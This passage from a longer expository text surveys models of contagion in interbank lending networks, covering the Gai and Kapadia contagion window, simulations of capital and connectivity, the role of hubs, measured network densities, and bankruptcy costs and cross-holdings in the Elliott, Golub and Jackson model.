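As the network gets denser, the two parts of R move in opposite directions, because each failed bank has more lenders but fewer lenders are vulnerable. R first exceeds 1 at an average degree of about 1.02 and drops below it again at about 5.8. Wide contagion is possible only between those values, since sparser networks have plenty of vulnerable banks but too few links to connect them, and in denser networks safe banks separate the vulnerable ones.

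The same reasoning gives the probability of a wide cascade in a very large network. It is the chance that the chain never dies out, which is the largest solution S of

S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

Once a cascade starts, safe banks begin to suffer double losses and fail as well. Watts found that the cascade typically spreads through the whole connected part of the network, not just the vulnerable cluster. Its size x is therefore very close to the solution of x = 1 − e^(−z × x), which depends on the number of links and hardly at all on how many banks are vulnerable. The table applies both formulas to the benchmark.

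| Average degree | Share of banks that are vulnerable | R | Probability of a wide cascade | Share of banks that fail if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 81% | 1.71 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 3 | 77% | 1.94 | 0.78 | 94% |
| 4 | 61% | 1.73 | 0.71 | 98% |
| 5 | 43% | 1.33 | 0.45 | 99% |
| 5.5 | 35% | 1.11 | 0.19 | over 99% |
| 6 | 28% | 0.91 | 0 | – |

As the average degree rises from 3 to 5.5, the probability of a cascade falls by three quarters, while its extent keeps rising but has almost no room left to grow. Greater density in this range therefore makes cascades rarer and lowers the average number of failures, but it does not limit the damage once a cascade has started.

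The window's position depends on the buffer. If buffers are 3% of assets instead of 4%, banks with up to six borrowers are vulnerable and the window extends to 9.1. If buffers are 5%, only banks with up to three borrowers are vulnerable and the window ends at 3.9.

### What happened in simulations of 1,000 banks

Gai and Kapadia drew 1,000 random networks of 1,000 banks for each average degree. In each network they wiped out all the outside assets of one bank, a shock they compare to a large fraud, and they counted a cascade only if more than 5% of banks failed. In the 2008 version, cascades were most frequent at average degrees between 3 and 4, where they occurred in about 80% of draws. At each degree above 8, cascades occurred in at most five of the 1,000 draws, but every cascade caused all the banks to fail.

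Gai and Kapadia (2009), in *A Network Model of Super-Systemic Crises*, used the same benchmark and again reported at most five cascades per 1,000 draws above degree 8, each of which spread to the whole network. Caccioli, Catanach and Farmer (2011), in *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion*, reran the published model with 10,000 banks and also found that contagion occurred only within a limited range of connectivity, and that collapses near the top of that range were rare but total.

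The results also don't depend on lenders losing everything. In another set of runs, Gai and Kapadia assumed that a failed bank's lenders lost its actual shortfall plus half of its remaining interbank debt. Fewer banks were vulnerable, so cascades became less likely, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The pattern also held when they added fire sales to the model.

However, the formula puts the top of the window at 5.8, well below the degrees at which simulated cascades still occurred, partly because it assumes an infinite number of banks. At an average degree of 6, R is 0.91, so a first default causes about ten more on average before the chain dies out. But once just under 1% of all banks have failed, so many safe banks suffer double losses that the rest of the network fails too. Ten banks are 1% of a network of 1,000, so a chain that would die out in an infinite network can reach this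 critical share in a finite one.

This effect is probably too small to explain the whole gap. Gai and Kapadia found that the window was only slightly wider with 1,000 banks than with 10,000. Watts simulated a case that leads to the same equation. At a degree of 6.14, slightly above the theoretical limit, one random trial in 1,000 still produced a cascade among 1,000 nodes.

The treatment of banks with exactly five borrowers may account for much of the remaining discrepancy. If one borrower defaults, such a bank's loss exactly equals its buffer. The bank is then safe under the vulnerability condition but fails under Gai and Kapadia's solvency condition, which requires assets to exceed debts. If these banks count as vulnerable, the window extends to about 7.5, which makes occasional cascades above 8 in a network of 1,000 banks much easier to explain. But the formula then gives a peak probability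 of 0.90 instead of 0.78, and the simulated peak was about 0.8. Rounding errors can settle such ties either way, so the simulations may have treated some of these banks as vulnerable and others as safe. The figure of 5.8 is right for the rule as stated, but too sensitive to the treatment of ties to use as an estimate of where a real system becomes safe.

### A transition in the number of links

This result differs from the shock-size threshold that Acemoglu and colleagues found, although both involve an abrupt change and a robust-yet-fragile network. In Gai and Kapadia's model, the shock is always the default of one bank, and the phase transitions occur as the average degree changes. Because lenders recover nothing, their losses don't depend on how far the first bank fell short of its debts.

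Identical shocks can therefore have very different outcomes, depending on where the first default happens. At an average degree of 5, about 45% of first defaults in a very large network bring down nearly every bank, and the other 55% fade out. For a default to spread this widely, at least one of the first bank's lenders has to belong to the large vulnerable cluster, but the first bank itself does not have to be vulnerable. Watts also observed that cascades can start at nodes next to the cluster, and found that counting these nodes along with the cluster predicted the frequency of cascades very well.

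Watts found cascades of all sizes near the lower end of the window, with small ones much more common than large ones. Near the upper end, cascades were either tiny or almost total. A system near the lower end would therefore produce some medium-sized cascades that might serve as a warning, while one near the upper end would look stable until almost all of it failed.

This limits what we can learn from a history without collapses. Above degree 8, Gai and Kapadia saw at most one first default in 200 bring down the whole system. At that rate, the system would have about a 61% chance of getting through 100 such defaults without a collapse. They concluded that the financial system's success in withstanding fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone about the future.

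They also suggested that the financial systems of developed countries lie near or above the top of the window, because contagious crises are rare and one empirical study had found an average degree of 15. However, that study measured payments between banks, not loans. If the average degree for loans were also 15, the benchmark formula would allow wide contagion only once buffers had fallen below 2% of assets, half the benchmark level. A recession could reduce every bank's capital that far, and a default that would once have been harmless could then spread.

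The limited evidence from actual exposures supports the same conclusion. Gai and Kapadia cite a study of Italian banks in which Mistrulli compared the recorded network of loans with an estimated one where every bank lends to every other. In the estimated network, the failure of a randomly chosen bank was less likely to cause contagion, but the contagion sometimes spread further.

### When lending grows along with the links

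So far we have assumed that a bank lends less to each borrower as it adds more of them. In practice, a bank with more borrowers will probably lend more in total. Whether density still protects the bank depends on whether its loan to each borrower shrinks.

The table below starts from the benchmark bank with four borrowers, which has a buffer of 4 and has lent 20 in total. Each row keeps the buffer at 4 but assumes a different relation between the number of borrowers and total lending.

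| How total lending grows with the number of borrowers | Loan to each borrower when there are eight | Vulnerable banks | Average degrees at which wide contagion is possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (fixed total exposure) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 borrowers | 1.02 to 5.8 |
| With the square root | 3.5 | 1 to 6 borrowers | 1.0 to 9.1 |
| In proportion (fixed exposure per link) | 5 | all with any borrowers | above 1, with no upper limit |
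| Faster (to the power 1.2) | 5.7 | all with 2 or more | above 1.35, with no upper limit |

As long as total lending grows more slowly than the number of links, each loan gets smaller, and a bank with enough borrowers is safe. The range of connectivity in which contagion can spread is wider but still has an upper limit. When lending grows in proportion to the number of links, loan size stays fixed and having more borrowers no longer protects a bank. If the fixed loan is larger than the buffer, as the loan of 5 is, every default brings down all of the defaulting bank's lenders and R equals z, as in the infection model of Blume and colleagues. If the loan were smaller than the buffer, 3 for example, no single default could bring down any bank. When lending grows faster than the number of links, adding borrowers turns safe banks into vulnerable ones. Gai and Kapadia accept that greater connectivity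 would then increase contagion risk without any offsetting benefit.

They consider this last case implausible. Haldane's figures give some reason to doubt this, since the financial links between countries grew larger and more numerous in the two decades before the crisis. But the figures compare lending with national output, not with banks' capital, so they don't show whether the average loan grew relative to the lender's capital.

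Gai and Kapadia later simulated a milder case to study credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. These had given banks more links to other financial firms and larger total exposures to them. The simulation starts with 100 banks, each with a 4% buffer and two links on average. A bank with j borrowers has

0.02 × j^0.85 + 0.03

of its assets in claims on other banks. With five borrowers this comes to about 11%, or 2.2% for each borrower. With 20 it is 28.5%, or 1.4% for each. Loans still shrink as links increase, but by only about a third when the number of links quadruples. Gai and Kapadia also kept the system's total capital constant while the number of institutions grew, so that buffers became thinner.

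Even so, a first failure was less likely to spread as links increased. When contagion did occur, it was again more extensive with more links. It took down about 5% of the system with an average of five links per bank, but became system-wide with ten or fifteen. The probability of contagion in these runs cannot be compared with the benchmark's, because in such a small system Gai and Kapadia counted every episode in which the first failure brought down more than one other bank.

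### Hubs, large banks and triangles

Unlike real interbank networks, random networks with Poisson links have no bank with vastly more links than the rest. Caccioli lists the features that studies of national banking systems have repeatedly found: a few hubs with very many links, a densely connected core, many triangles of banks that all deal with one another, and a tendency for banks with few links to deal with hubs. In the threshold models, some of these features make contagion more likely and others make it less likely.

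Caccioli and colleagues compared Poisson networks with networks of the same size in which the number of links follows a power law, so that most banks have few links and a handful of hubs have many. Wide cascades were rarer in the networks with hubs when the first bank to fail was chosen at random. If the most connected bank failed first, a cascade was much more likely than after a random failure. The extent of the cascades hardly changed in either case.

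Watts explained why unequal numbers of links can stabilize a network. A node with few neighbours is easy to tip, but it has few others to pass the change on to, so unequal numbers of links narrow the window. Nodes that are easy to tip for another reason, such as a low threshold, can have many neighbours and spread the change efficiently, so unequal thresholds widen the window. For banks, a thin buffer has the same effect as a low threshold.

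Watts also gives the probability that a node with k neighbours starts a cascade as 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the vulnerable cluster's share of the network. If s is 2%, a node with five neighbours has about a 10% chance of starting one, and a hub with 50 has about a 64% chance. Near the top of the window in a Poisson network, hardly any node has many more links than average, so hubs have no special role there.

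Caccioli and colleagues raised the capital buffer from 4% to 6% at the hubs, the 5% of banks with the most links. When a random bank failed first, this protected the network no better than giving the same extra capital to banks picked at random. Hubs in this model divide their loans among so many borrowers that they fail late, after the cascade has already brought down many other banks, so extra capital at the hubs does not stop it.

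In a further experiment, the number of links followed a Poisson distribution, but bank sizes followed a power law and each bank lent more to larger borrowers. A bank with many borrowers could then fail because one large borrower defaulted, which widened the range of average degrees at which contagion could spread. Raising the buffers of the largest 5% of banks now helped. At high average degrees, it cut the probability of contagion by more than half compared with raising the buffers of random banks.

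Caccioli and colleagues also varied banks' size and number of links independently, to see which matters more in the first bank to fail. At low average degrees, the failure of the most connected bank was more likely to cause contagion than the failure of the biggest, while at high average degrees the reverse was true. They concluded that size deserves more attention than connectedness, since real networks seem to have many links per bank. However, the experiment excludes the common case in which the biggest bank is also the most connected.

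Networks are more stable when banks with few links tend to deal with well-connected ones. A bank with many borrowers is hard to bring down in this model, so it keeps defaults from spreading between the weaker banks around it. Caccioli and colleagues found that the contagion window narrowed when they rewired the network in this way. It widened when they linked banks with similar numbers of links, which put vulnerable banks next to each other. Cascades in the first of these networks were still large at high degrees. *A framework for analyzing contagion in assortative banking networks* (2016) extends Gai and Kapadia's mathematics to networks with any such tendency, so the effect can now be studied analytically as well as by simulation.

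Triangles have the opposite effect. Caccioli cites a study of a Watts-type model in which more clustering (a larger share of triangles) made wide cascades more likely. A plausible reason is that two banks in the same triangle often have a lender in common, so a safe bank, which would survive a single default, is more likely to be hit by two early on, and that can bring it down. This doesn't contradict the advantage that Blume and colleagues found in small closed groups, because losses from several neighbours don't add up in their infection model.

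### Proofs for networks with unequal loans

Gai and Kapadia assume that banks divide their loans equally, which simplifies the model but is one of its least realistic assumptions. In *Resilience to contagion in financial networks*, Amini, Cont and Minca (2011) dropped this assumption and replaced the approximate argument about chains with rigorous proofs. In their model, the number of links, the size of each loan and the buffer can vary from bank to bank, and only the choice of who is linked to whom is random.

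Their key idea is to look at single loans instead of whole banks. A link is contagious if the loss on it would exceed the lender's buffer, so that this one default is enough to bring the lender down. A bank can have some contagious links and some harmless ones. Let μ(j,k) be the share of banks with j borrowers and k lenders, p(j,k) the fraction of those banks' loans that are contagious, and λ the average degree. The measure of resilience is

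1 − the sum of j × k × μ(j,k) × p(j,k)/λ over all j and k

If this quantity is positive, a sufficiently small fraction of initial defaults causes only a negligible fraction of banks in a large network to default. If it is negative, the network almost certainly contains a set of banks that makes up a positive share of the system and in which any one bank's default brings down all the others. With equal loans, the threshold is the same as Gai and Kapadia's.

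When every bank has the same number of links, the sum is the average number of contagious links per bank. Suppose each bank has ten borrowers and ten lenders, has lent 20 in total and has a buffer of 4.

- If it lends 2 to each borrower, no link is contagious, and the measure is 1, its highest possible value.
- If it lends 6 to one borrower and divides the remaining 14 among the other nine, it has one contagious link. The measure is 0, exactly on the border.
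- If it lends 5 to each of two borrowers and 1.25 to each of the others, it has two contagious links. The measure is −1, and one default can bring down a large part of the system.

The number of links, total lending and capital are the same in all three cases. A regulator therefore can't judge from density alone whether a network is safe, because that depends on how many loans are large compared with the lender's buffer. Amini and colleagues also observed that networks with the same average number of links could amplify small shocks to very different degrees, and that contagion did not consistently rise or fall with connectivity.

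For networks that pass the test, they derive how much a small shock grows. Let Q be the sum in the formula above. If the banks that fail first have d lenders each, every one of them leads on average to

(d/λ) × Q/(1 − Q)

further defaults. In the Poisson benchmark Q equals R. At an average degree of 8 a typical first default therefore causes about half a further default, compared with about ten at degree 6, where Q is close to 1. The formula also separates two things that make a bank dangerous: how many lenders it has, and how fragile the system around it is. A bank with many lenders does little harm in a network with few contagious links.

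Amini and colleagues checked the theory on a simulated network of 10,000 banks, with links and loan sizes modelled on data from Brazil. They let 0.1% of the banks fail at random and varied the minimum ratio of capital to interbank loans. The number of further defaults rose steeply once the ratio fell below the critical value. It agreed well with the formula, so the results apply to networks of realistic size and not just in the infinite limit. The simulation does not test the assumption that banks with given numbers of links connect at random, since the simulated network was random too.

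In all these models, banks are healthy until the initial shock, and nothing else changes during the cascade. Guo and Yan (2025), in *Particle Systems with Local Interactions via Hitting Times and Cascades on Graphs*, let each bank's health fluctuate continuously, so defaults can begin at any time. Their condition for a well-behaved system again concerns connected clusters. The banks that would fail if all their borrowers defaulted must never form an infinite connected group. This is stricter than the same condition applied only to banks that a single default could bring down. The clusters also change over time, because a run of bad luck can push neighbouring banks towards failure together and join separate clusters.

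## How capital and the number of links act together in simulated banking systems

The contagion window in random networks widens as capital falls, so the effect of extra links depends on how well capitalised the banks are. Nier, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Network models and financial stability*, varied capital and density in simulated banking systems. Their benchmark has 25 banks, and each possible loan from one bank to another exists with a probability of 0.2. Loans between banks make up 20% of all assets, and each bank's capital is 5% of its assets. The average bank then looks like this:

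| Assets | Amount | Debts and capital | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside assets | 4,000 | Deposits | 3,750 |
| Loans to banks | 1,000 | Debts to banks | 1,000 |
| | | Capital buffer | 250 |

All loans are the same size, and total exposure again stays fixed as links are added. Nier and colleagues wiped out all the outside assets of one bank and counted the defaults, including that bank's own. They repeated this for every bank in the network and averaged the results over 100 random networks for each setting. The average number of defaults doesn't separate the probability of contagion from its extent.

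As in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, losses fall first on a bank's capital, then on the banks that lent to it, and then on its depositors. When the average bank loses 4,000, its capital absorbs 250, other banks lose the whole 1,000 it owes them, and depositors lose the remaining 2,750. A lender that fails as a result passes on only the part of its loss that exceeds its own capital. In Gai and Kapadia's model, lenders lose the full loan at every step, so the same first default can spread much further.

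### Why the number of defaults traces an M

Nier and colleagues raised the link probability from 0 to 1 with capital at 1%, 3% and 7% of assets. At each capital level, the number of defaults rose, dipped, rose again and finally fell, roughly in an M shape.

May and Arinaminpathy (2009), in *Systemic risk*, reproduced most of this with simple arithmetic. They replaced the random network with one in which every bank has the average number of lenders, which is 24p for a link probability of p. The hit bank's lenders share a loss of 1,000, so each loses 1,000/(24p), and all fail if this is more than their capital. The table gives the results for the three levels of capital, counting only the hit bank and its direct lenders.

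| Link probability | Lenders per bank | Loss to each lender | Defaults at 1% capital (buffer 50) | Defaults at 3% (buffer 150) | Defaults at 7% (buffer 350) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 417 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 208 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 139 | 8.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 83 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 19.2 | 52 | 20.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

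Each extra lender adds a default as long as each lender's loss exceeds its capital, but every lender survives once the loss drops below capital. This happens at a link probability of about 0.83 with 1% capital, 0.28 with 3% and 0.12 with 7%. At 1% capital, more links therefore keep adding defaults until five out of every six possible loans exist, and by then 21 of the 25 banks fail. At 7%, more links start to reduce defaults once the average bank has three lenders.

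This explains the right-hand peak of the M. The left-hand peak comes from defaults among the lenders' own lenders. With 1% capital and a link probability of 0.15, the hit bank's 3.6 lenders each lose 278, absorb 50 and pass on 228. Each of their own lenders then loses 63, which is enough to make it fail too, and the total comes to about 14 defaults. At a link probability of 0.3, the direct lenders lose only 139 each and pass on 12 to each of their own lenders. A bank would need five such losses to fail, which is rare, so the total drops to about nine. It then rises again as the number of direct lenders grows.

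May and Arinaminpathy compared their thresholds for 1% and 3% capital with the simulated curves and found good agreement. The arithmetic also shows that Nier and colleagues were too broad in concluding that poorly capitalised systems are more fragile when connectivity is high. At 1% capital, this is true over most of the range of connectivity but not at the highest levels. In the complete network, each of the other 24 banks loses 42 and has 50 in capital to absorb it, so only the bank that took the initial shock fails.

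If capital falls below 0.83% of assets, all 25 banks in the complete network fail together. Below that level, a bank's interbank debts of 1,000 are larger than the combined buffers of the other 24 banks. Acemoglu and colleagues require the same condition for a complete network to collapse after a large shock. The simulations meet it only when capital is extremely low.

### What the averages leave out

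Calculations based on averages predict a sudden change where the simulations show a gradual one. At the benchmark link probability of 0.2, they predict that the direct lenders all start to fail when capital drops to 4.2% of assets. In the simulations, the change is spread between about 4.8% and 3.5%. Capital is a fixed share of assets, so lenders with more links can absorb larger losses because they have larger balance sheets. In its formal version of the model, *On Global Stability of Financial Networks* defines a bank's assets as its share of outside assets plus its debts to other banks. Under that definition, with 4% capital, a bank with five lenders would have a buffer of 202 and fail after losing 208, while a bank with six lenders would have a buffer of 210 and survive the same loss.

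Averages also do not show that some banks take several losses at once. Suppose the first bank to fail has brought down five lenders in the 25-bank system. Of the 19 banks not yet affected, May and Arinaminpathy estimate that one would be hit three times, four twice and eight once. In a system of 250 banks with the same average number of links, only about one bank would be hit twice. Small systems are therefore more exposed to the multiple losses that Gai and Kapadia could ignore in the early stages of a cascade.

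These multiple losses matter most when capital is very low. At a link probability of 0.2, the number of defaults in the simulations stays at about six as capital falls from 4% to 1%, because the next banks exposed can absorb the losses that reach them. Below 1%, defaults rise steeply, and with no capital every bank fails. May and Arinaminpathy put the first of these later defaults at a slightly higher capital level, about 1.6%, when the bank that has taken three losses fails.

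### When every bank loses capital first

Nier and colleagues concluded that a general loss of capital could make links between banks transmit shocks instead of absorbing them. They represented a recession as a lower starting level of capital, without simulating the recession itself, and then let a single bank fail as before.

Two of their systems, a dense one with a link probability of 0.5 and a sparse one with a link probability of 0.1, show how the reversal works. When capital is 3% of assets, a first default in the dense system brings down no other bank, because the failed bank's 12 lenders lose 83 each and have capital of 150. In the sparse system, a first default leads to three or four defaults in all. If a recession then halves every bank's capital to 1.5% of assets, or 75, the dense system becomes the more dangerous of the two. The 12 lenders can no longer absorb a loss of 83, so 13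 banks default, compared with eight or nine in the sparse system, where losses now reach the lenders' lenders. At a link probability of 0.9, however, each lender would lose only 46 and survive even with the reduced capital.

The dense system also gives little warning, because its lenders' capital could fall by over two fifths, from 150 to 84, without changing the effect of a single default.

*On Global Stability of Financial Networks* found similarly sharp changes in a much larger set of simulations. In one case, ten banks in a network of 100 equal-sized banks, with six links on average, lost half their outside assets. As capital fell below a threshold of 10% or 15% of assets, depending on how the links were distributed, the share of banks that failed rose more than ninefold. These thresholds are much higher than those of Nier and colleagues, partly because ten banks took the initial shock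 instead of one. Sparser networks of equal-sized banks were more stable in these simulations, probably in part because the initial shocks hit between 10% and 90% of the banks and left fewer healthy ones to share the losses.

### Larger loans, fewer banks and a hub

Nier and colleagues also increased the amount of interbank lending while keeping the number of links the same. Further defaults began once interbank loans passed 18% of total assets, and the total number of defaults soon reached about six, even though banks had to hold capital against the extra loans. If the average bank's interbank lending doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, its assets grow to 6,000 and its capital rises from 250 to 300. But the loss to each of a failed bank's lenders doubles from 208 to 417, which is more than its capital. The total stays at about six because the extra capital does limit the next round of losses. Each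 failed lender passes on only 117, or 24 to each of its own lenders, which also have 300 of capital.

In another experiment, they divided an economy of the same size among fewer banks. A loss of 4,000 at one bank caused one default in a system of 25 banks and three in a system of ten. They inferred that more concentrated banking systems are more fragile, because each bank's failure affects a larger part of the system.

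The average number of lenders per bank suggests a different reason. In both systems, a failed bank's lenders survive if there are more than four of them. With a link probability of 0.2, the average bank has 4.8 lenders when there are 25 banks but only 1.8 when there are ten. If the ten banks had a link probability of 0.5, the average bank would have 4.5 lenders, and a typical default would not spread. So this experiment mostly shows the effect of having fewer lenders, and we can learn little from it about what would happen if banks merged and kept their old trading partners.

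To imitate the hubs of real banking systems, Nier and colleagues gave one bank extra links and removed links elsewhere to keep the total the same. Interbank loans were 30% of assets and capital was 5%. When the hub was no better connected than the other banks, its failure caused about 5.7 defaults. Defaults rose to ten when the hub was linked to about 42% of the other banks, then fell as it gained more links.

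The turning point is close to where the hub's debts to other banks equal the loss that remains after its own capital is gone. With ten lenders, both amounts are about 3,600. Beyond that, additional lenders share a loss that no longer grows. With 15, each would lose about 235, less than the average buffer of 286. A hub is therefore most dangerous at an intermediate number of links, for the same reason that the whole network is.

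### Unequal networks and UK capital levels

Much of the later work on unequal networks tests whether this holds for more realistic patterns of lending. In *Defuse the Bomb*, Chinazzi, Pegoraro and Fagiolo (2015) found that Gai and Kapadia's pattern of rarer but larger crises at high connectivity held under a range of network structures. They also confirmed that hubs make a system more resistant to random failures but more vulnerable when a hub fails. A bank's number of links mattered more than its size, whereas Caccioli and colleagues concluded the opposite for networks with many links per bank.

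Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, made the most systematic comparison. They simulated 100 banks in four kinds of network:

- regular networks, in which every bank has the same number of links;
- random networks;
- scale-free networks, which have a few hubs;
- core-periphery networks, in which the hubs also lend heavily to one another.

The simulations varied density from 2% to 50%, using 500 networks of each kind at each density and holding total exposure fixed. When exposure per link was fixed instead, contagion simply increased with density.

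In their model, a loan loses value before the borrower defaults, because default becomes more likely as the borrower's capital shrinks. The effect is small at first and grows rapidly as the borrower nears failure. They measured contagion by the losses that follow the initial shock and its direct effects, rather than by the number of defaults. The banks all started with the same total assets and capital, and the initial shock was either the default of three banks or the loss of half of every bank's capital buffer.

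After three banks defaulted, contagion losses in the random, scale-free and core-periphery networks first rose with density and then fell. In regular networks, extra links soon made losses negligible. When every bank lost capital, density did not affect losses in regular networks, because a bank with twice as many borrowers lent half as much to each. In the other networks, losses were high at low densities and dropped abruptly as density increased. The drop came at the lowest density in random networks and at the highest in scale-free ones, where the largest banks were most densely linked to one another.

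Sparse, unequal networks, which most resemble real interbank lending, were the riskiest because their core banks had much larger interbank exposures than other banks but no more capital. As density rose, lending became more even, and the core banks' exposures shrank relative to their capital. When total interbank exposures were larger, losses did not drop until density was higher. Halving total exposures greatly reduced losses.

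The ranking changed when Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson gave the banks capital and exposures based on UK data from 2013. Core banks in the UK held more capital relative to their interbank exposures than core banks in the first set of simulations. Contagion losses fell sharply, and losses after individual defaults no longer rose as density began to increase. So the sparse core-periphery pattern is much less dangerous when core banks have more capital than other banks. This supports rules that require the most important banks to hold extra capital.

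They also tested which features of a network predicted losses after core banks defaulted, using networks with a density of 5%, close to that of the UK network. When all banks were alike, losses were smaller in networks where banks had more links on average, but larger when the defaulting banks had more lenders. With UK balance sheets, the average number of links no longer predicted losses, but the number of lenders to the defaulting banks still did.

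### How dense real lending networks are

Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson found that, among UK banks with at least one link, 2% to 6% of the possible links existed. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because banks reported only their largest exposures. In *The missing links* (2017), Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues collected confidential data on 13 interbank networks and found that large national systems were similarly sparse, while small groups of banks were often dense. The table shows six of these networks.

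| Network | Banks | Density | Average number of borrowers per bank | Equal-sized loans that would be as concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 535 | 1.1% | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | 159 | 2.2% | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 592 | 3.3% | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Brazil | 112 | 4.1% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| South Korea | 18 | 85.9% | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Canada (major banks only) | 6 | 98.3% | 4.9 | 3.8 |

The last column gives an equivalent number of equal loans, calculated as one divided by the average score on a standard concentration index. A bank's score is the sum of the squared shares of its lending that go to each borrower, so a bank with four equal loans scores 1/4.

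In the 25-bank system of Nier and colleagues, the safe range begins at a density of 12%, 28% or 83%, depending on capital. The four large national systems are far below even the lowest of these. But comparing densities exaggerates the gap, because a lender's protection depends on how many borrowers it has. With 3% capital and a fifth of its assets in interbank loans, a bank must divide those loans equally among at least seven borrowers to survive the default of one. Seven borrowers are 29% of the other banks in a system of 25 but only 1.4% in a system of 500. German banks have almost 20 borrowers on average, so they appear to be comfortably past this threshold.

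These banking systems appear less safe once loan size is taken into account. The average German bank's lending is as concentrated as if it were split equally among about three borrowers. In Italy, the Netherlands and Brazil, the equivalent number is two or fewer. At 7% capital, the same calculation requires three equal borrowers. As in the examples based on Amini and colleagues' measure, one or two large loans can leave a bank vulnerable no matter how many small ones it adds.

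How much this matters depends on total lending between banks, and a fifth of assets may be too high a figure for large banks. Craig, Karamysheva and Salakhova, in *Unveiling the truth*, studied the reported exposures of 62 major European banks from 2013 to 2019 and described interbank exposures as a tiny share of the banks' portfolios. If a bank has 7% capital and lends 5% of its assets to other banks, it can lose all of those loans and remain solvent, however few borrowers it has.

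Craig and colleagues also found that direct lending networks were sparse, fairly stable over time and organised around a few very well-connected banks. They attribute the sparseness to the cost of setting up and maintaining lending relationships, which gives most banks a reason to keep few links. But the hubs at the core of a national system typically have more than half of the possible links among themselves, so a single density figure for the whole country describes neither the core nor the banks around it.

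## Losses that grow as they pass from bank to bank

In the simulations of Nier and colleagues, each failed bank's capital absorbs part of the loss, so the loss shrinks as it spreads. But a default can add to the loss through legal fees, lost customers and hurried sales of assets. If these bankruptcy costs exceed the failed bank's capital buffer, the bank passes on a larger loss than it received.

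### Bankruptcy costs

Suppose bank B has lent 20 to bank A, and bank C has lent 20 to B. Each bank has a buffer of 4, and A loses 10 on its mortgages.

| | No bankruptcy costs | Each default costs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss that A passes to B | 6 | 11 |
| Loss that B passes to C | 2 | 12 |
| Result at C | C survives with 2 left | C fails and passes on 13 |

With bankruptcy costs, each default subtracts 4 from the loss and adds 5. In a longer chain, the loss would grow by 1 at every bank until it reached the full 20 that each bank has lent.

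Spreading the loss still helps, but bankruptcy costs raise the number of lenders needed to stop the cascade. Two equal lenders to A would lose 3 each and survive if there were no bankruptcy costs, but with those costs they would lose 5.5 each and fail, and stopping the cascade would take three lenders. Having slightly too few lenders also does more damage than having far too few, because each extra lender that fails adds its own bankruptcy costs. If A's default cost its lenders 30 in all, five lenders would fail and pass on 35, seven would fail and pass on 37, and eight would survive and pass on nothing. Total exposure is the same in all these cases.

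*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012) cites an estimate that default costs a firm an average of 21.7% of the market value of its assets, with wide variation. The banks in the earlier simulations mostly had buffers of 1% to 7% of assets. If default were anywhere near as costly for banks, losses would easily grow along a chain. Gai and Kapadia's assumption that lenders recover nothing has a similar effect. Acemoglu and colleagues also allow for the value a bank loses when it has to sell its project early.

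If default costs nothing, a cascade only determines who bears a given loss. But when bankruptcy is costly, as Stiglitz points out in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, the number of defaults itself matters, and the structure of the network can affect that number.

### Firms that own shares of one another

Elliott and colleagues built their model, circulated in 2012 and published in 2014, around such a sudden drop in value when a firm fails. The firms own shares of one another instead of lending to one another, and each also has its own asset. Elliott and colleagues define a firm's market value as what its outside shareholders ultimately receive.

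Suppose two firms each own half of the other, and outside shareholders own the remaining halves. Of every 1 that firm 1 earns, half goes to its outside shareholders and half to firm 2. Firm 2 passes half of what it receives to its own outside shareholders and the other half back to firm 1, and so on. Adding up all the rounds, firm 1's outside shareholders get 2/3 and firm 2's get 1/3. For any number of firms, the market values are

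v = A(p − b)

where p lists the values of the firms' assets, b lists the costs of any failures, and the matrix A gives each firm's ultimate share in every other firm's assets. Firm i bears the same share of firm j's failure costs as it has in firm j's assets.

Now suppose each firm has an asset worth 70, and a firm fails if its value drops below 50. Each failure destroys another 30. (These numbers are adapted from an example by Elliott and colleagues.) Firm 1's asset falls to 30. Before failure costs, the firms are worth 43.3 and 56.7, so only firm 1 fails. Firm 2 bears a third of firm 1's failure cost, so its value drops to 46.7 and it fails too. The firms end up worth 13.3 and 26.7, which means an initial loss of 40 has cost the shareholders 100 in total.

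The failure costs cause all of this growth. Without them, the shareholders would lose exactly 40 in total, however the firms were linked, because each column of A adds up to 1.

A shareholder loses money as soon as the firm's value falls, but a lender loses nothing until the borrower's buffer is gone. In their *Online Appendix* (2014), Elliott, Golub and Jackson therefore present the model as an approximation to debt only for borrowers that already can't repay in full. Lenders first write down their loans gradually, then lose a further amount at once when the borrower's business breaks down. This means the model doesn't describe a healthy system receiving its first shock.

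Direct holdings can be a poor guide to which firms depend on which. In one three-firm example, firm 2 directly owns only 10% of firm 3, but its outside shareholders have a claim to 66% of firm 3's assets because firm 2 also owns 85% of firm 1, which owns 75% of firm 3.

### Integration and diversification

Elliott and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can become more interconnected. Integration, c, is the share of each firm that other firms own, and diversification, d, is the number of firms that hold that share. Raising d with c fixed adds links without changing total exposure, while raising c with d fixed makes the existing links larger.

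A wide cascade requires a first failure, other firms that depend on the failed firm enough to fail too, and a network connected enough to spread the failures further. Integration makes firms depend more on one another but less on their own assets, so a first failure becomes less likely. Diversification connects the network but makes each firm depend less on any other single firm. The risk of a wide cascade is therefore highest at intermediate levels of integration and diversification.

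A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose every firm has d owners among the other firms and owns shares in d of them, all assets are worth 1, and one asset becomes worthless. A direct owner holds c/d of the affected firm and passes on a fraction c of what it receives, so its own outside shareholders lose at least c(1 − c)/d. Indirect holdings can add to this loss, but the total can't exceed c/d. For very large networks in which a firm fails after losing 7% of its value, the main proposition of Elliott and colleagues gives the following results.

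| Share of each firm that other firms own | Numbers of owners at which a sizeable share of firms fails | Numbers of owners at which contagion is impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | none | all |
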